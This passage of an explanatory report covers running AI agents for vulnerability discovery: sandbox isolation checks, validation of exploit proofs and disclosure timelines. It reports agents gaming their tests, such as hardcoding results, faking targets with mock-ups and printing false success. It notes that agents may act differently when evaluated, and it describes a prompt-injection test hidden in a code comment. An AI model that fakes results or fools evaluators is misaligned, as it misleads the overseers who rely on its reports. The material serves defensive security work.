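| System owner's permission | Written permission for 14 days of sandbox testing |
| Approval | Name of the operator, Monday, 9:20 |

The version field includes patched builds so that the agent can rerun the proof of concept after it writes a fix. Without that entry, the retest would need a new request.

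The controller can enforce most of these entries by itself, but the permitted effect is harder to enforce because a firewall can't distinguish a request that reads an invoice from one that deletes it. After each run, the controller can compare the service's database with the starting copy and stop the campaign if any record has changed. This check detects damage only after it has happened, but the damage is limited to made-up invoices.

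Once the operator approves the request, the agent can work unattended within it. It can rewrite the exploit, restore the target, try again and test its patch. It has to stop and ask if the work requires a different target, a new connection, a credential, more time or a different effect. For example, if it finds signs that the same flaw also lets customers delete invoices, it reports that and waits for someone to approve a second request.

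### Approving each run or a whole campaign

The request above covers a campaign of up to 20 runs. The company could instead ask the operator to approve every run, but if each answer took ten minutes, the 20 runs would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes waiting, nearly the whole time allowed. Larger projects would need far more attention. The agents in the Linux run worked through 2,308 candidate flaws in 30 hours, so even one approval per candidate would have required a decision every 47 seconds on average.

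Having a person approve every run may also miss the most serious mistakes. In Anthropic's incidents, neither the company nor its testing partner knew that the machines were online. An operator asked to approve each run would probably have read the same false description every time and approved the run.

In a campaign, one badly drawn boundary affects every run, so the approval should cover only one flaw and one target. It should lapse if the sandbox's settings or the agent's model change, or if the stop control ends a run. Approving each run separately makes more sense when a run could do harm the company can't undo. The invoice company's policy, for instance, requires two people to approve a run against the live service.

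A new sandbox also warrants closer monitoring. According to Turner, the NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run their first experiments during office hours, when more people are available to watch, and move to nights and weekends after the controls have proved effective.

### Checking the isolation first

Anthropic concluded that careful validation of every internet access path before its tests began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The invoice company can check its sandbox with harmless programs before it loads any exploit:

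| Check | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Connect from the sandbox to the copy of the invoice service. | The connection works. |
| Try to connect to a public website, the live invoice service and an internal company server. | Every attempt fails and triggers an alert. |
| Repeat those attempts with only the first network control on, then with only the second. | Each control blocks every attempt by itself. |
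| Search the sandbox for real credentials and customer data. | The search finds none. |
| With administrator rights inside the sandbox, try to change the firewall, the timer and the logs. | Every attempt fails. |
| Start a harmless program that never finishes. | The controller ends it after 5 minutes. |
| Use the stop control during a harmless run. | The program stops, and the network and model connections close within seconds. |
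| Save a marker file, delete the machine and start a new one. | The new machine does not contain the file. |

The first check shows that the sandbox's network works. Without it, a broken network cable could make the second check appear to succeed. The third is necessary because a test of two controls together will pass even if one of them does nothing. The fifth uses administrator rights because a successful exploit may obtain them.

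An ordinary script should carry out these checks, because an agent that stays inside the sandbox may not have tried to leave. The Five Eyes agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. The script should run before every campaign and after any change to the sandbox.

The agent needs a separate test. Czarniak recommends that people try to manipulate it before the company lets it start sandboxes and run code. A tester at the invoice company could hide a harmless instruction in a comment in the library, such as "include this word in the report", and see whether the agent obeys.

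Even a sandbox that passes every check may have a weakness that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's did in July. The company should keep live monitoring and the automatic stop on during every run.

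## Checking whether an exploit proves a real vulnerability

When a sandbox run ends, the invoice company has a log, a proof of concept and an agent's report that the exploit worked. Someone still has to decide whether the report is true. A proof of concept raises the invoice flaw's risk score enough to require a review within an hour instead of on the next working day. A false proof would get the same priority and push real flaws down the queue.

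Deciding whether an exploit proves a real vulnerability depends mainly on the test oracle, the result that counts as a pass. For some flaws, anyone can interpret that result, but others need a person who knows what the system should allow.

### What a test oracle can settle

Memory errors are the clearest to check. If an agent suspects that a program writes outside its own memory, it can send the program an input and watch for a crash. No program should corrupt memory, so the agent doesn't need to know anything about the business. Czarniak calls this check a binary oracle and thinks it explains the surge of AI-discovered flaws in browsers and operating systems.

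An authorisation flaw causes no crash, and the invoice service answers the forbidden request with a valid invoice. To recognise the flaw, the oracle needs information about who should be able to see that invoice, and the code may not contain it. If the agent's two test accounts belonged to an accountant and one of the accountant's clients, the first account would receive the second account's invoice and the test would report a flaw, even though the service had worked correctly. Business-logic flaws raise the same difficulty, since a shop that lets customers use a discount code twice may have made a mistake or may be running a promotion.

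Czarniak warns that with flaws like these, an agent whose attempt fails can't reliably tell whether the flaw is imaginary or the attempt was faulty. The agent may also report success when a malformed request has only crashed an unrelated background process. Giving it the company's internal documents helps only partly, because they are often out of date or contradict each other. If the invoice company wrote its access rules before it had any accountants as customers, an agent that relies on those rules will mistake accountants' normal use for an attack.

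Once someone has decided what a piece of software should allow, a program can often check whether an exploit broke that rule. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system of agents that reproduces published vulnerabilities. For one of these, a missing authorisation check, CVE-GENIE's test added a dataset with a known identifier, ran an exploit that tried to delete it without logging in, and then checked whether it was still in the database. A deleted dataset is almost as clear a result as a crash, because a stranger should never be able to delete a customer's data.

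The agent must not be able to fake the result. *Ulysses* (2026) presents a system that checks for eight kinds of effect from attacks on web applications. Its oracle contains randomly generated strings, and the system accepts an exploit only if the agent submits the right one. The agent also has no access to the parts of the oracle that listen for an attack's effects, so it can't send them a false signal. *Antiproof* (2026) uses a similar challenge. Its developers review each oracle once for each capability an attacker might gain, instead of reviewing every finding. This saves reviewers time, but a mistake in the oracle would affect every later test that uses it.

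The invoice company can build its own version. Before each run, the controller writes a new random number into one of account B's made-up invoices. The test passes only if the agent returns that number while logged in as account A. An engineer confirms beforehand that neither account has permission to see the other's invoices. The controller must also not log the agent in as account B, or the agent could get the number without using the flaw.

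### The routing rule

Czarniak recommends using automated tests to decide which reports an engineer should read. For every flaw it reports, the agent must supply a repeatable test, such as a script, that runs automatically in a sandbox. If the test fails, the system discards the report. If it succeeds, an engineer judges whether an attacker could reach the flawed code in the deployed system, what privileges the attacker would need, and how an attack would affect the business.

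The engineer checks the exploit because even a working one can prove a flaw that hardly matters. According to Czarniak, agents often produce such exploits. The vulnerable code may belong to an old feature that nobody can use any more, or the flaw may be one that only an administrator can trigger and that gives them no new powers.

Suppose engineers review only the reports for which the agent's test succeeds. In a hypothetical batch of 100 reports, 40 describe real flaws. The tests succeed for 30 of these and, by mistake, for 6 of the 60 false reports. Engineers then review 36 reports instead of 100, which saves 32 hours at half an hour per report. A careful engineer will probably notice the 6 false proofs, but nobody will review the 64 discarded reports, which include 10 real flaws.

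In *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them*, an article from the security training organisation SANS, Sims separates leads from validated findings. A lead is worth investigating, but it becomes a finding only when someone has tested and proved it. This is as strict as Czarniak's rule about what should reach the engineers who write fixes, but it allows unproved reports to be kept as leads.

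The routing rule works best where the oracle is clear, and Czarniak advises teams to reserve intensive agent audits mainly for important components with clear oracles. He makes an exception for login and identity systems. He expects more false reports there but considers the extra work worthwhile because a failure would do so much damage. The code that controls who can see which invoice arguably deserves the same treatment.

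### Proofs that only look successful

*POC-GYM* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an apparent success is false. The researchers had agents try to write proofs of concept for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java software. A proof counted as an apparent success if it finished without an error, printed a success message and, in most runs, reached a chosen point in the code. Of 338 runs, 116 met these conditions. The researchers then traced which code each proof had executed. Only 65 had reached the vulnerable code, and these covered 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities.

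The other 51 failed in several ways. Some proofs hardcoded the expected result. In others, the agent wrote its own copy of the faulty routine and attacked that. One proof printed a success message even when its own check failed. Another created the expected file through the software's normal functions, much as if the invoice agent had downloaded an invoice its account was allowed to see.

The stricter test made the apparent successes more trustworthy. When proofs had to reach the chosen point, 43 of 64 apparent successes were in the right place, compared with 22 of 52 without that requirement. Agents in the stricter runs also received more guidance, so the test may not account for all of the improvement. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may fake fewer results. A proof can also execute the vulnerable code without exploiting it, so the combined total of 65 may still overstate the number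 of real exploits.

Agents can also fake the target. While choosing models for CVE-GENIE, Ullah and colleagues found that agents that couldn't install the real software sometimes built a simplified mock-up instead, and some kept it even after five rounds of feedback. CVE-GENIE therefore has separate agents that review the work. In one case, a test accepted any output that contained the name of the expected error, which a script could print. The reviewing agent objected, and the next version checked the software's version number and whether the error came from the right file. A company could use such reviewers to remove crude fakes before an engineer sees them.

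Control runs can reveal a false proof, because an exploit should stop working when the flaw is absent and a harmless input should not produce the same result. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, applied both controls to a published benchmark of AI-generated proofs. Of the 30 proofs he could judge against a patched version of the software, 20 still produced the claimed result. Harmless input also produced the result in 7 of 19 tests. One proof for the encryption library OpenSSL, whose code contained the comment "simulate vulnerability", crashed both the vulnerable and fixed versions because it misused the library in a way that could crash any version.

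Chen describes these results as exploratory, and they come from a single benchmark. The figure of 20 may also be too high. Some of the supposedly patched versions ran on old systems that had no fix available, so a proof that still worked there could have been genuine.

A newly discovered flaw has no patched version to test against, but the invoice company can compare request types instead. The agent reported that only one type of request lacks the ownership check, so it can ask for the same invoice through another type, which the service should refuse. If the service returns the invoice, either account A has permission to see it or the flaw affects more request types than the agent reported.

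Weak oracles also make published success rates hard to compare. In *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that their system, Cve2PoC, reproduced 82.9% of 387 vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages and 54.3% of 230 vulnerabilities in a second benchmark covering Go, JavaScript and Python. These successes were determined by the system's own oracle, which checks whether the proof ran without an error, then looks for success messages and other evidence, and uses a language model to judge unclear cases. The researchers agree that a proof should fail on a patched version, but none of these checks tests for that, so some of the reported successes may be false.

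False proofs of concept can mislead people outside the team that wrote them. In December 2025, the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw that became known as React2Shell. Supposed proofs of concept soon spread online. Lachlan Davidson, who had reported the flaw, warned that many of them worked only if a website's developers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors, which the real flaw did not require. A defender who ran one of these proofs against an ordinary vulnerable server would see it fail and might conclude that the server was safe. The hundreds of non-working proofs that followed the PHP fixes in October 2026 created the same risk.

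### Real flaws that fail the test

The routing rule can cause a similar mistake when it closes a ticket because a test failed. Studies of published vulnerabilities show how often this could happen, because nearly all the flaws they cover are real and a failed test usually reflects a problem with the agent or its test environment.

CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 (51%) of 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Under the routing rule, a company would have discarded the other 413, even though many of those failures were not evidence about the flaw. In Shaikh's breakdown, the system couldn't set up the software in 110 cases, reached its time or cost limit in 198, and hit other technical errors in 52.

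A second attempt by a different method can trigger many of these flaws. Shaikh ran FORGE on 287 vulnerabilities that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce and triggered 182 of them. FORGE failed on 89 that CVE-GENIE had reproduced. At least one of the two systems succeeded on 498 of the 603 vulnerabilities that FORGE attempted. Although FORGE doesn't attack the original software, its successes are a good reason to keep a ticket open after one failed attempt.

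Flaws that involve a login are especially likely to fail the test. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried agents on 80 web vulnerabilities in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*. The best agent's proofs ran in 70% of cases but triggered the flaw in only 21.3%. The agents had no browser and often couldn't log in, and they did much worse with incomplete login details. The invoice flaw needs a logged-in customer, so if the operator had forgotten to set up the test accounts, the exploit would have failed and the system would have discarded a correct report.

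Later models are stronger, but they still struggle with software that is hard to run. *ReproBench* (2026), published in September, tested five models on reproducing 30 vulnerabilities from scratch, including some in router software. Each model had three attempts at each vulnerability. Only 11 of the 150 combinations of model and vulnerability came close to full marks for triggering the flaw in the real target. By November, according to Zhang and colleagues, agents had shown they could discover and validate vulnerabilities in real software at an expert level without human help. These findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues recorded the best performance anyone had demonstrated, and an agent can reach that level on some software while failing on much of the rest.

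*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safer way to treat failures. The researchers gave their agents the source code, the type of weakness and its suspected location for 40 critical web vulnerabilities. The agents exploited 12 within five attempts, and the researchers do not count the other 28 as disproved. In their design, a report the agents can't confirm stays in the queue for a person to review. But this brings back the workload the routing rule was meant to remove. In the hypothetical batch of 100 reports, the engineer would get all 64 discarded tickets back.

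Sorting the failures by cause would return fewer tickets. Cve2PoC does something similar when it decides what to try next. If a proof contains a coding error, the system repairs the code, and if the plan of attack was wrong, it makes a new plan. When Liu and colleagues removed the part of the system that diagnoses failures and remembers earlier attempts, its success rate on the JavaScript benchmark fell from 82.9% to 59.7%. The invoice company could apply the same idea to its tickets:

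- **The test never worked properly.** The software didn't start, the login failed or the script contained an error. The ticket stays open, and the agent tries again by another method.
- **The service blocked the attack.** The log shows that the ownership check ran and refused the request. The system closes the ticket and keeps the log.
- **The cause is unclear.** The ticket waits for an engineer, with systems that hold customer data first.

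The cause of a failed exploit should come from the controller's log, because the agent might misjudge why it failed. An engineer should also reopen a random sample of closed tickets every month, because otherwise the company would not know how many real flaws it was dismissing.

None of these steps helps with a flaw that the agent never reports. Czarniak warns that agents may silently miss vulnerabilities that depend on new techniques, so a short list of proven flaws doesn't show that the rest of the code is safe.

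### Anthropic's triage figures

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the vulnerabilities that its Claude models find in open-source software. These are the figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates that the firms judged valid | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers after the firms' review | 1,862 |
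| Findings reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched | 629 |

Six outside firms do the reviews. They reproduce each issue, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report if they confirm it. They judged 6,009 of 6,376 findings (94.2%) valid.

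That percentage describes only the findings that the firms reviewed. The rate among the other 31,590 candidates may be higher or lower. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis before triage, so the total may include some weak guesses. The reviewed findings are also not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity ones. The remaining candidates would include about 29,800 real flaws if 94.2% were valid, but about 15,800 if only half were. The published figures can't show which estimate is closer. Reviewing a random sample of 400 remaining candidates would give the valid share to within about five percentage points.

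"Valid" here also covers duplicates of previously reported flaws and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. A "valid" verdict from the firms therefore means that a bug is real, but a company using the routing rule would still have to judge its business effect.

The 3,225 findings sent to maintainers without the outside check make up 63% of all reports. Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, which is reasonable if they have the time and skill to check them. Sending findings directly warns other maintainers sooner but leaves them to sort the real flaws from the false ones. Anthropic's totals for reported findings fell between October and November because it discovered that many were duplicates of its other findings.

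The 629 patches amount to about 12% of the reported flaws. The rest may still be real, since patches take a long time to create and Anthropic may not know about every one. The company considers patches a more reliable measure of the programme's impact than the firms' verdicts, but a slower one. It also says independent human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can disclose. Better models alone won't remove that limit, because they also produce more findings to review.

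### A reviewer's checklist for the invoice flaw

Before a lead becomes a finding, Sims wants the tester to show what happened, which security boundary the attacker crossed, how to reproduce the result and whether the problem is reachable in the deployed system. Combined with the control runs, his questions give the invoice company's reviewer this checklist:

| Question | What the reviewer looks for |
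|---|---|
| Did the test use the real software? | The log shows Release 8.2 with the company's current copy of the library. The agent did not build a mock-up or change the service's code. |
| Did the claimed effect happen? | The agent returned the random number from account B's invoice, and the log shows that it was logged in as account A. |
| Should the service have refused? | Account A is not account B's accountant, and no other feature gives it permission to see the invoice. |
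| Does the effect disappear when it should? | The service refuses when account A asks for the same invoice through a request type that has the ownership check. |
| Does the exploit use the reported flaw? | The successful request passes through the code with the missing check, not through a different flaw. |
| Can an attacker reach the flaw? | The live service runs the same code, accepts this type of request and has no other control in front of it that would block the attack. |
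| What does the attacker need? | An ordinary customer account is enough. The reviewer also checks whether an attacker could guess the invoice numbers. |
| What harm did the test demonstrate? | One customer can read another's invoice. The test did not show that a customer can change or delete invoices. |
| Can someone else repeat it? | A colleague runs the script in a new sandbox and gets that sandbox's new random number. |

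The fifth question is easy to overlook because an exploit can work but prove a different flaw from the one being checked, as some did in OpenAI's early Linux run.

The reviewer checks whether the vulnerability is reachable by comparing the sandbox's settings with those of the live service, which avoids the risk of running the exploit on the live service.

Some answers change the flaw's priority without making it less real. If invoice numbers run in sequence, an attacker could collect invoices from many customers. If each number is long and random, the attacker would first have to get one from somewhere else. The company should fix the flaw in both cases, but the first is much more urgent.

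The reviewer records one of three decisions: confirmed, rejected with a reason, or not yet proved. A ticket marked "not yet proved" goes to whoever can supply the missing fact. If the log doesn't show which account was logged in, the agent should run the test again. If nobody on the security team knows whether account A is allowed to see account B's invoices, the reviewer should ask customer support, because another run won't help.

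The review doesn't have to delay the fix, because the agent can draft a patch while the reviewer works through the checklist. If the reviewer rejects the proof, the company has wasted only the agent's work on the draft.

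## Deciding who may receive exploit code, and when

After the reviewer confirms the invoice flaw, the company keeps the proof of concept in restricted storage, but several groups have a reason to want it. The developer who will finish the patch needs to see the flaw happen. The library's maintainers need enough detail to fix their own code, and other companies that use the library will eventually need to know they are exposed. Because the company can't take the code back once it's shared, it should release the code to one group at a time and give each group only what its work requires.

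### From the sandbox to the public

For the invoice company, the release rules could look like this:

| Who receives the code | Who approves | Form of the code | Storage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox | The operator who approves the run request | Every version that the agent writes | The controller deletes everything except the log and the final proof of concept. |
| The security team | The same operator, in the same request | The final proof of concept and the log | Only named people can open the encrypted storage, and each visit leaves an entry in the audit log. |
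| The developer who fixes the flaw | One approver from the security team | An automated test that fails until the patch works | The developer runs the test from the restricted storage and puts no copies in tickets, chat or email. |
| The library's maintainers | Two approvers | A small test that triggers the flaw in the library itself | The report goes through the maintainers' private channel, never a public issue tracker. |
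| The public | Two approvers, after the maintainers agree or the deadline passes | An advisory with the affected versions, the fix and the signs of an attack. Exploit code needs a separate decision. | None. The company assumes that attackers will keep a copy. |

The maintainers don't have the invoice service, so the original proof of concept would be of little use to them. The agent can rewrite it as a test against the library in a small sample application. That version also leaves out the company's server addresses and account names, which would help an attacker if the report leaked. Someone should run the new test in the sandbox before sending it, because the rewritten code may not trigger the flaw.

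OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets similar storage rules. The company prefers to report flaws to a vendor's security address or through GitHub's private reporting feature, and it manages these reports on an internal mailing list with restricted access. Its disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI uses the affected software. The invoice company should make the same check, since another of its services may use the library.

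Staff can easily break a storage rule by accident when they use an AI assistant. In May 2026, a contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) wrote that maintainers now use language models to develop fixes and write advisories, and worried that public AI services might train on those conversations and make the same flaw easier for other users to find. The message cited no case of this happening, but a simple way for the company to avoid the risk is to use only services whose contracts forbid training on its data.

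A model developer's terms may limit sharing too. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos model, at first required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would let partners share findings and code with outsiders, including the public, if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. The approvers should check such terms before releasing anything.

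### How long the details stay private

Organisations that report many flaws state in advance how long they will wait before publishing the details. Anthropic has been giving maintainers 90 days. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter targets for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027: 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, changed its own policy in the month Anthropic announced these targets. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team no longer gives vendors extra time before publication if they have issued a patch. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline.

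| | Anthropic, from 2027 | Google Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | None |
| Full technical details after a patch | Usually 30 days later | On the deadline | Usually when the maintainer agrees |
| Flaws under active exploitation | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | A separate Google policy applies | OpenAI may publish without consent |
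| Extra time | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | Rare exceptions for hardware | Case by case |

Anthropic and OpenAI also require human review. At OpenAI, a security engineer reviews every automatically generated report before it goes out. Anthropic says a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding it reports under this policy. The deadlines don't cover the unreviewed findings Anthropic sends to some projects, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

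Google's change helps vendors that patch early and hurts those that patch late. Under Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy, which applied until November, if a vendor patched a flaw on day 47, the details came out on day 77. They now come out on day 90, so users get 43 days to install the patch instead of 30. If a vendor patches on day 83, its users get a week, because the details come out on day 90 instead of day 113. When the deadline falls to 30 days, vendors will have to write the patch and users will have to install it within those 30 days.

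Anthropic's policy allows more time when a patch arrives late. If a maintainer fixes a critical flaw on day 29, full technical details will usually stay private until about day 59. But under the same policy, Anthropic also aims to share details after the deadline or after a patch, whichever comes first. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck criticised the same apparent contradiction in an earlier version of the policy. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic announces a flaw in outline when the patch appears and adds the technical details a month later. A company that writes its own policy should give those two dates separately.

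Google and Anthropic shortened their deadlines because they think a private flaw no longer stays private for long. Some evidence supports this. Other people were discussing nearly a third of OpenAI's Linux findings within ten days. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that its bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Some of that growth may reflect a rise in reports overall, and neither figure shows how many of the other finders are attackers.

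OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the growth in AI-discovered flaws. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open-ended because the company expected its models to find more complex bugs, which might take longer to fix. That remains a reasonable concern. Maintainers can't necessarily fix a flaw three times as fast as before just because attackers may well rediscover it within weeks. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers will burn out and give up, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them fix its reports before more serious ones from other people. Ivan Milenkovic of the security firm Qualys considered the vendors' objection to a sudden change fair, but added that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline", according to Infosecurity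 Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*.

Google and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Google's Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline, arguing that severity affects the harm a flaw can do but not the chance that an attacker will find it. Greater severity also makes publishing an unfixed flaw more harmful, which supports Google's view. Anthropic's two deadlines have a practical advantage, though, because a maintainer with ten reports can use them to decide which ones to fix first.

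The invoice flaw has a severity rating of 6.5, which counts as medium, so Anthropic's deadline would be 45 days. The company can protect its own customers immediately by patching its private copy of the library, after which the delay affects only the library's other users.

If the maintainers don't reply, the company needs another recipient. Anthropic aims to take a report to an outside vulnerability coordinator after 15 days without a response. Coordinators, which include some government agencies, can help reach the maintainers and warn affected companies without making the vulnerability public.

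Active exploitation can also trigger legal reporting deadlines. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act came into force in December 2024, and under the text as adopted, its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 to manufacturers of software and hardware products on the EU market. A manufacturer that learns a flaw in its product is being actively exploited must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. These reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act calls for a description of the general nature of the exploit but does not require manufacturers to submit working code.

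A successful test in the company's own sandbox doesn't trigger this deadline, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. An invoice service that customers use only through a website is probably outside the Act. If the company also sells an app that needs the service to work, the service may count as part of that product. Volunteers who maintain a library without commercial activity aren't manufacturers. Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that provide sustained support for open-source products, have lighter duties, but they must report active exploitation to the extent that they are involved in development.

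### Proving that a finding exists without revealing it

During the private period, outsiders have to take the finder's word that a flaw exists and somebody has reported it. Since July 2025, Project Zero has tried to make this stage more visible. Willis (2025) announced that the team would name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. These details give attackers a hint about where to look. Anthropic's public ledger reveals less at that stage because it uses a hash.

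A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, which always produces 128 letters and digits. The same document always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the document, or to find a second document that produces the same string.

The invoice company could use a hash as follows:

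1. It writes down the finding, including the library, the version, the missing check and the steps that reproduce the flaw.
2. It computes the hash of that document and publishes only the hash.
3. After the private period ends, it publishes the document.
4. Anyone can hash the document and compare the result with the string from step 2. If they match, the company wrote the document before it published the hash and hasn't changed it since.

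Anthropic fixes the order of the fields and removes the spaces between them so that everyone hashes exactly the same characters. Its document also contains a separate hash of the proof-of-concept file. Anthropic can therefore publish the report while keeping the exploit private, and later show the exploit to one trusted person, who can check it against the hash to confirm that it is the original file.

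A hash hides a document only if nobody can guess the contents. If the invoice company hashed the short sentence "The library has a missing ownership check", an attacker could hash thousands of similar sentences until one matched. A long report is much harder to guess, and adding a long random number to the document makes guessing practically impossible.

Anthropic's ledger reveals each finding in stages. Before the maintainers hear about a flaw, its entry shows only the hash and a commitment date. After the report goes out, the entry also shows the status, the discovery date and the severity assessments. The project's name and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure window closes. A hash stays on the ledger even if Anthropic withdraws its finding, which makes it harder to publish many guesses and quietly remove the wrong ones.

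The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that the commitment date is correct. Anthropic takes the commitment dates from its own records and says they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants proof of a date needs an independent copy of the ledger from that day. On Anthropic's dashboard, "disclosed" means reported to the maintainers, not made public.

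The ledger does let outsiders check some of Anthropic's promises. In June 2026, Garrity counted ten undisclosed findings that had passed the 90-day deadline and 168 more that would reach it within a month. He also found patches that appeared to predate Anthropic's reports, so someone else may have found those flaws first. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone could repeat the count. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days to fix overdue critical and high-severity flaws before it published them.

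### Whether to publish the exploit

Publishing a working exploit alongside a security advisory lets users test whether the patch protects their systems and helps them write rules that detect attacks. Without the exploit, they may have to reconstruct it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, cite earlier research in which nearly half of published vulnerabilities had no working proof of concept or had one that other people couldn't reproduce. Researchers also learn from detailed reports. Google will automatically publish reports that are submitted to its main bounty programme from 1 December 2026 onwards and earn at least $10,000, no sooner than 30 days after the fix.

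The argument against publishing exploit code is that it saves attackers the work of writing it. This mattered a great deal when an expert needed weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. At that time, keeping an exploit private for 30 days after a patch could protect many users.

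AI models weaken the arguments for both withholding and publishing exploit code. If an attacker's model can derive the exploit from the patch, withholding the code protects users for less time. Defenders can use a model to write their own test, so they also gain less from publication. The effect depends on how reliably and quickly models can do these tasks.

In 2025, two models tested by Zhao and colleagues produced working proofs of concept for only 8% of 100 web vulnerabilities from a description alone. Adding the patch raised this to 13% for one model and 20% for the other. In *Patch-to-PoC* (February 2026), Pu, Li and colleagues gave an agent the patches for 100 Linux kernel flaws that people were known to have exploited. The agent triggered 56 of the flaws, and an average attempt took 19 minutes and cost about $4. These proofs of concept only crashed the kernel, and turning a crash into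 control of the machine is much harder.

Xiao and colleagues measured that harder step at Anthropic, with the model's safeguards switched off. Claude Mythos Preview produced 14 proofs of concept and 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. The first exploit took just under an hour. That patch's source code was public 18 days before the repaired browser came out, so an attacker could have had an exploit before users could install the update. The test used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, and an attack on a real user would probably have to get past the browser's other defences. On Windows, where the model had no source code, it produced 8 full exploits from 21 patches at an average cost of about $2,000.

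These results don't show how much of the success came from the patch, since a capable model might have found the flaws anyway. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *CyberBinGym*, giving their agents compiled programs without source code or a description of the flaw. On 20 tasks, the best agent exploited two programs (10%) without the patched version and five (25%) with it, so few that the size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 100 tasks, the same agent triggered the target flaw in 88 and exploited 20. When the researchers turned on standard protections for those 20 programs, the agent exploited only two.

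Withholding exploit code still slows some attackers, particularly when the flaw is hard to exploit or the target is well defended. It offers little protection when the patch makes the attack obvious. For example, the invoice patch adds an ownership check to one type of request, and a competent reader could work out the attack in minutes without AI.

Evidence from real attacks suggests that relatively few flaws need this much care. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google found attackers had exploited about one in 431 vulnerabilities published in 2026. But Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of the year, up from 127 in all of 2025, and its researchers think most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. They suggest that AI tools may be helping attackers use patches and published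 proofs of concept, though the figures don't separate AI's effect from other causes.

The invoice company can test how much protection secrecy would give. Before the patch becomes public, it can give a fresh agent in the sandbox only the patch and the old version of the library, and see whether the agent reproduces the exploit. If the agent succeeds within an hour, the company should assume attackers will have the exploit on the day the patch appears. Publishing a harmless test with the patch would then help defenders more than attackers. If several attempts fail, the company has a better reason to hold the exploit back for 30 days, although an attacker may have a stronger model or more patience.

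In either case, the private period effectively ends when the fix enters the library's public code. The company should ask the maintainers to publish the fix, the new version and the advisory together, so users can install the fix as soon as attackers can study it.

### How many reports maintainers can handle

The maintainers may not have time to read the report. AI has made it easy to write convincing reports about flaws that don't exist, and a maintainer has to investigate each one before rejecting it. The volunteer-led project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to remove the financial reason for submitting poor reports. Ending the bounty deters people who send reports for money, but it also means that careful researchers no longer get paid.

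GitHub kept its bounty but now requires reports to include a working demonstration and stay within the programme's scope, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes. Checking a demonstration is much quicker than investigating a theory, though a false one can still waste an engineer's time.

Hackaday also reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, treats any bug found with AI as already public, and asks whoever reports one to verify it and help with the fix. If the invoice library's maintainers did the same, the company's report could become public immediately. The company should therefore read a project's rules and patch its own service before reporting a bug.

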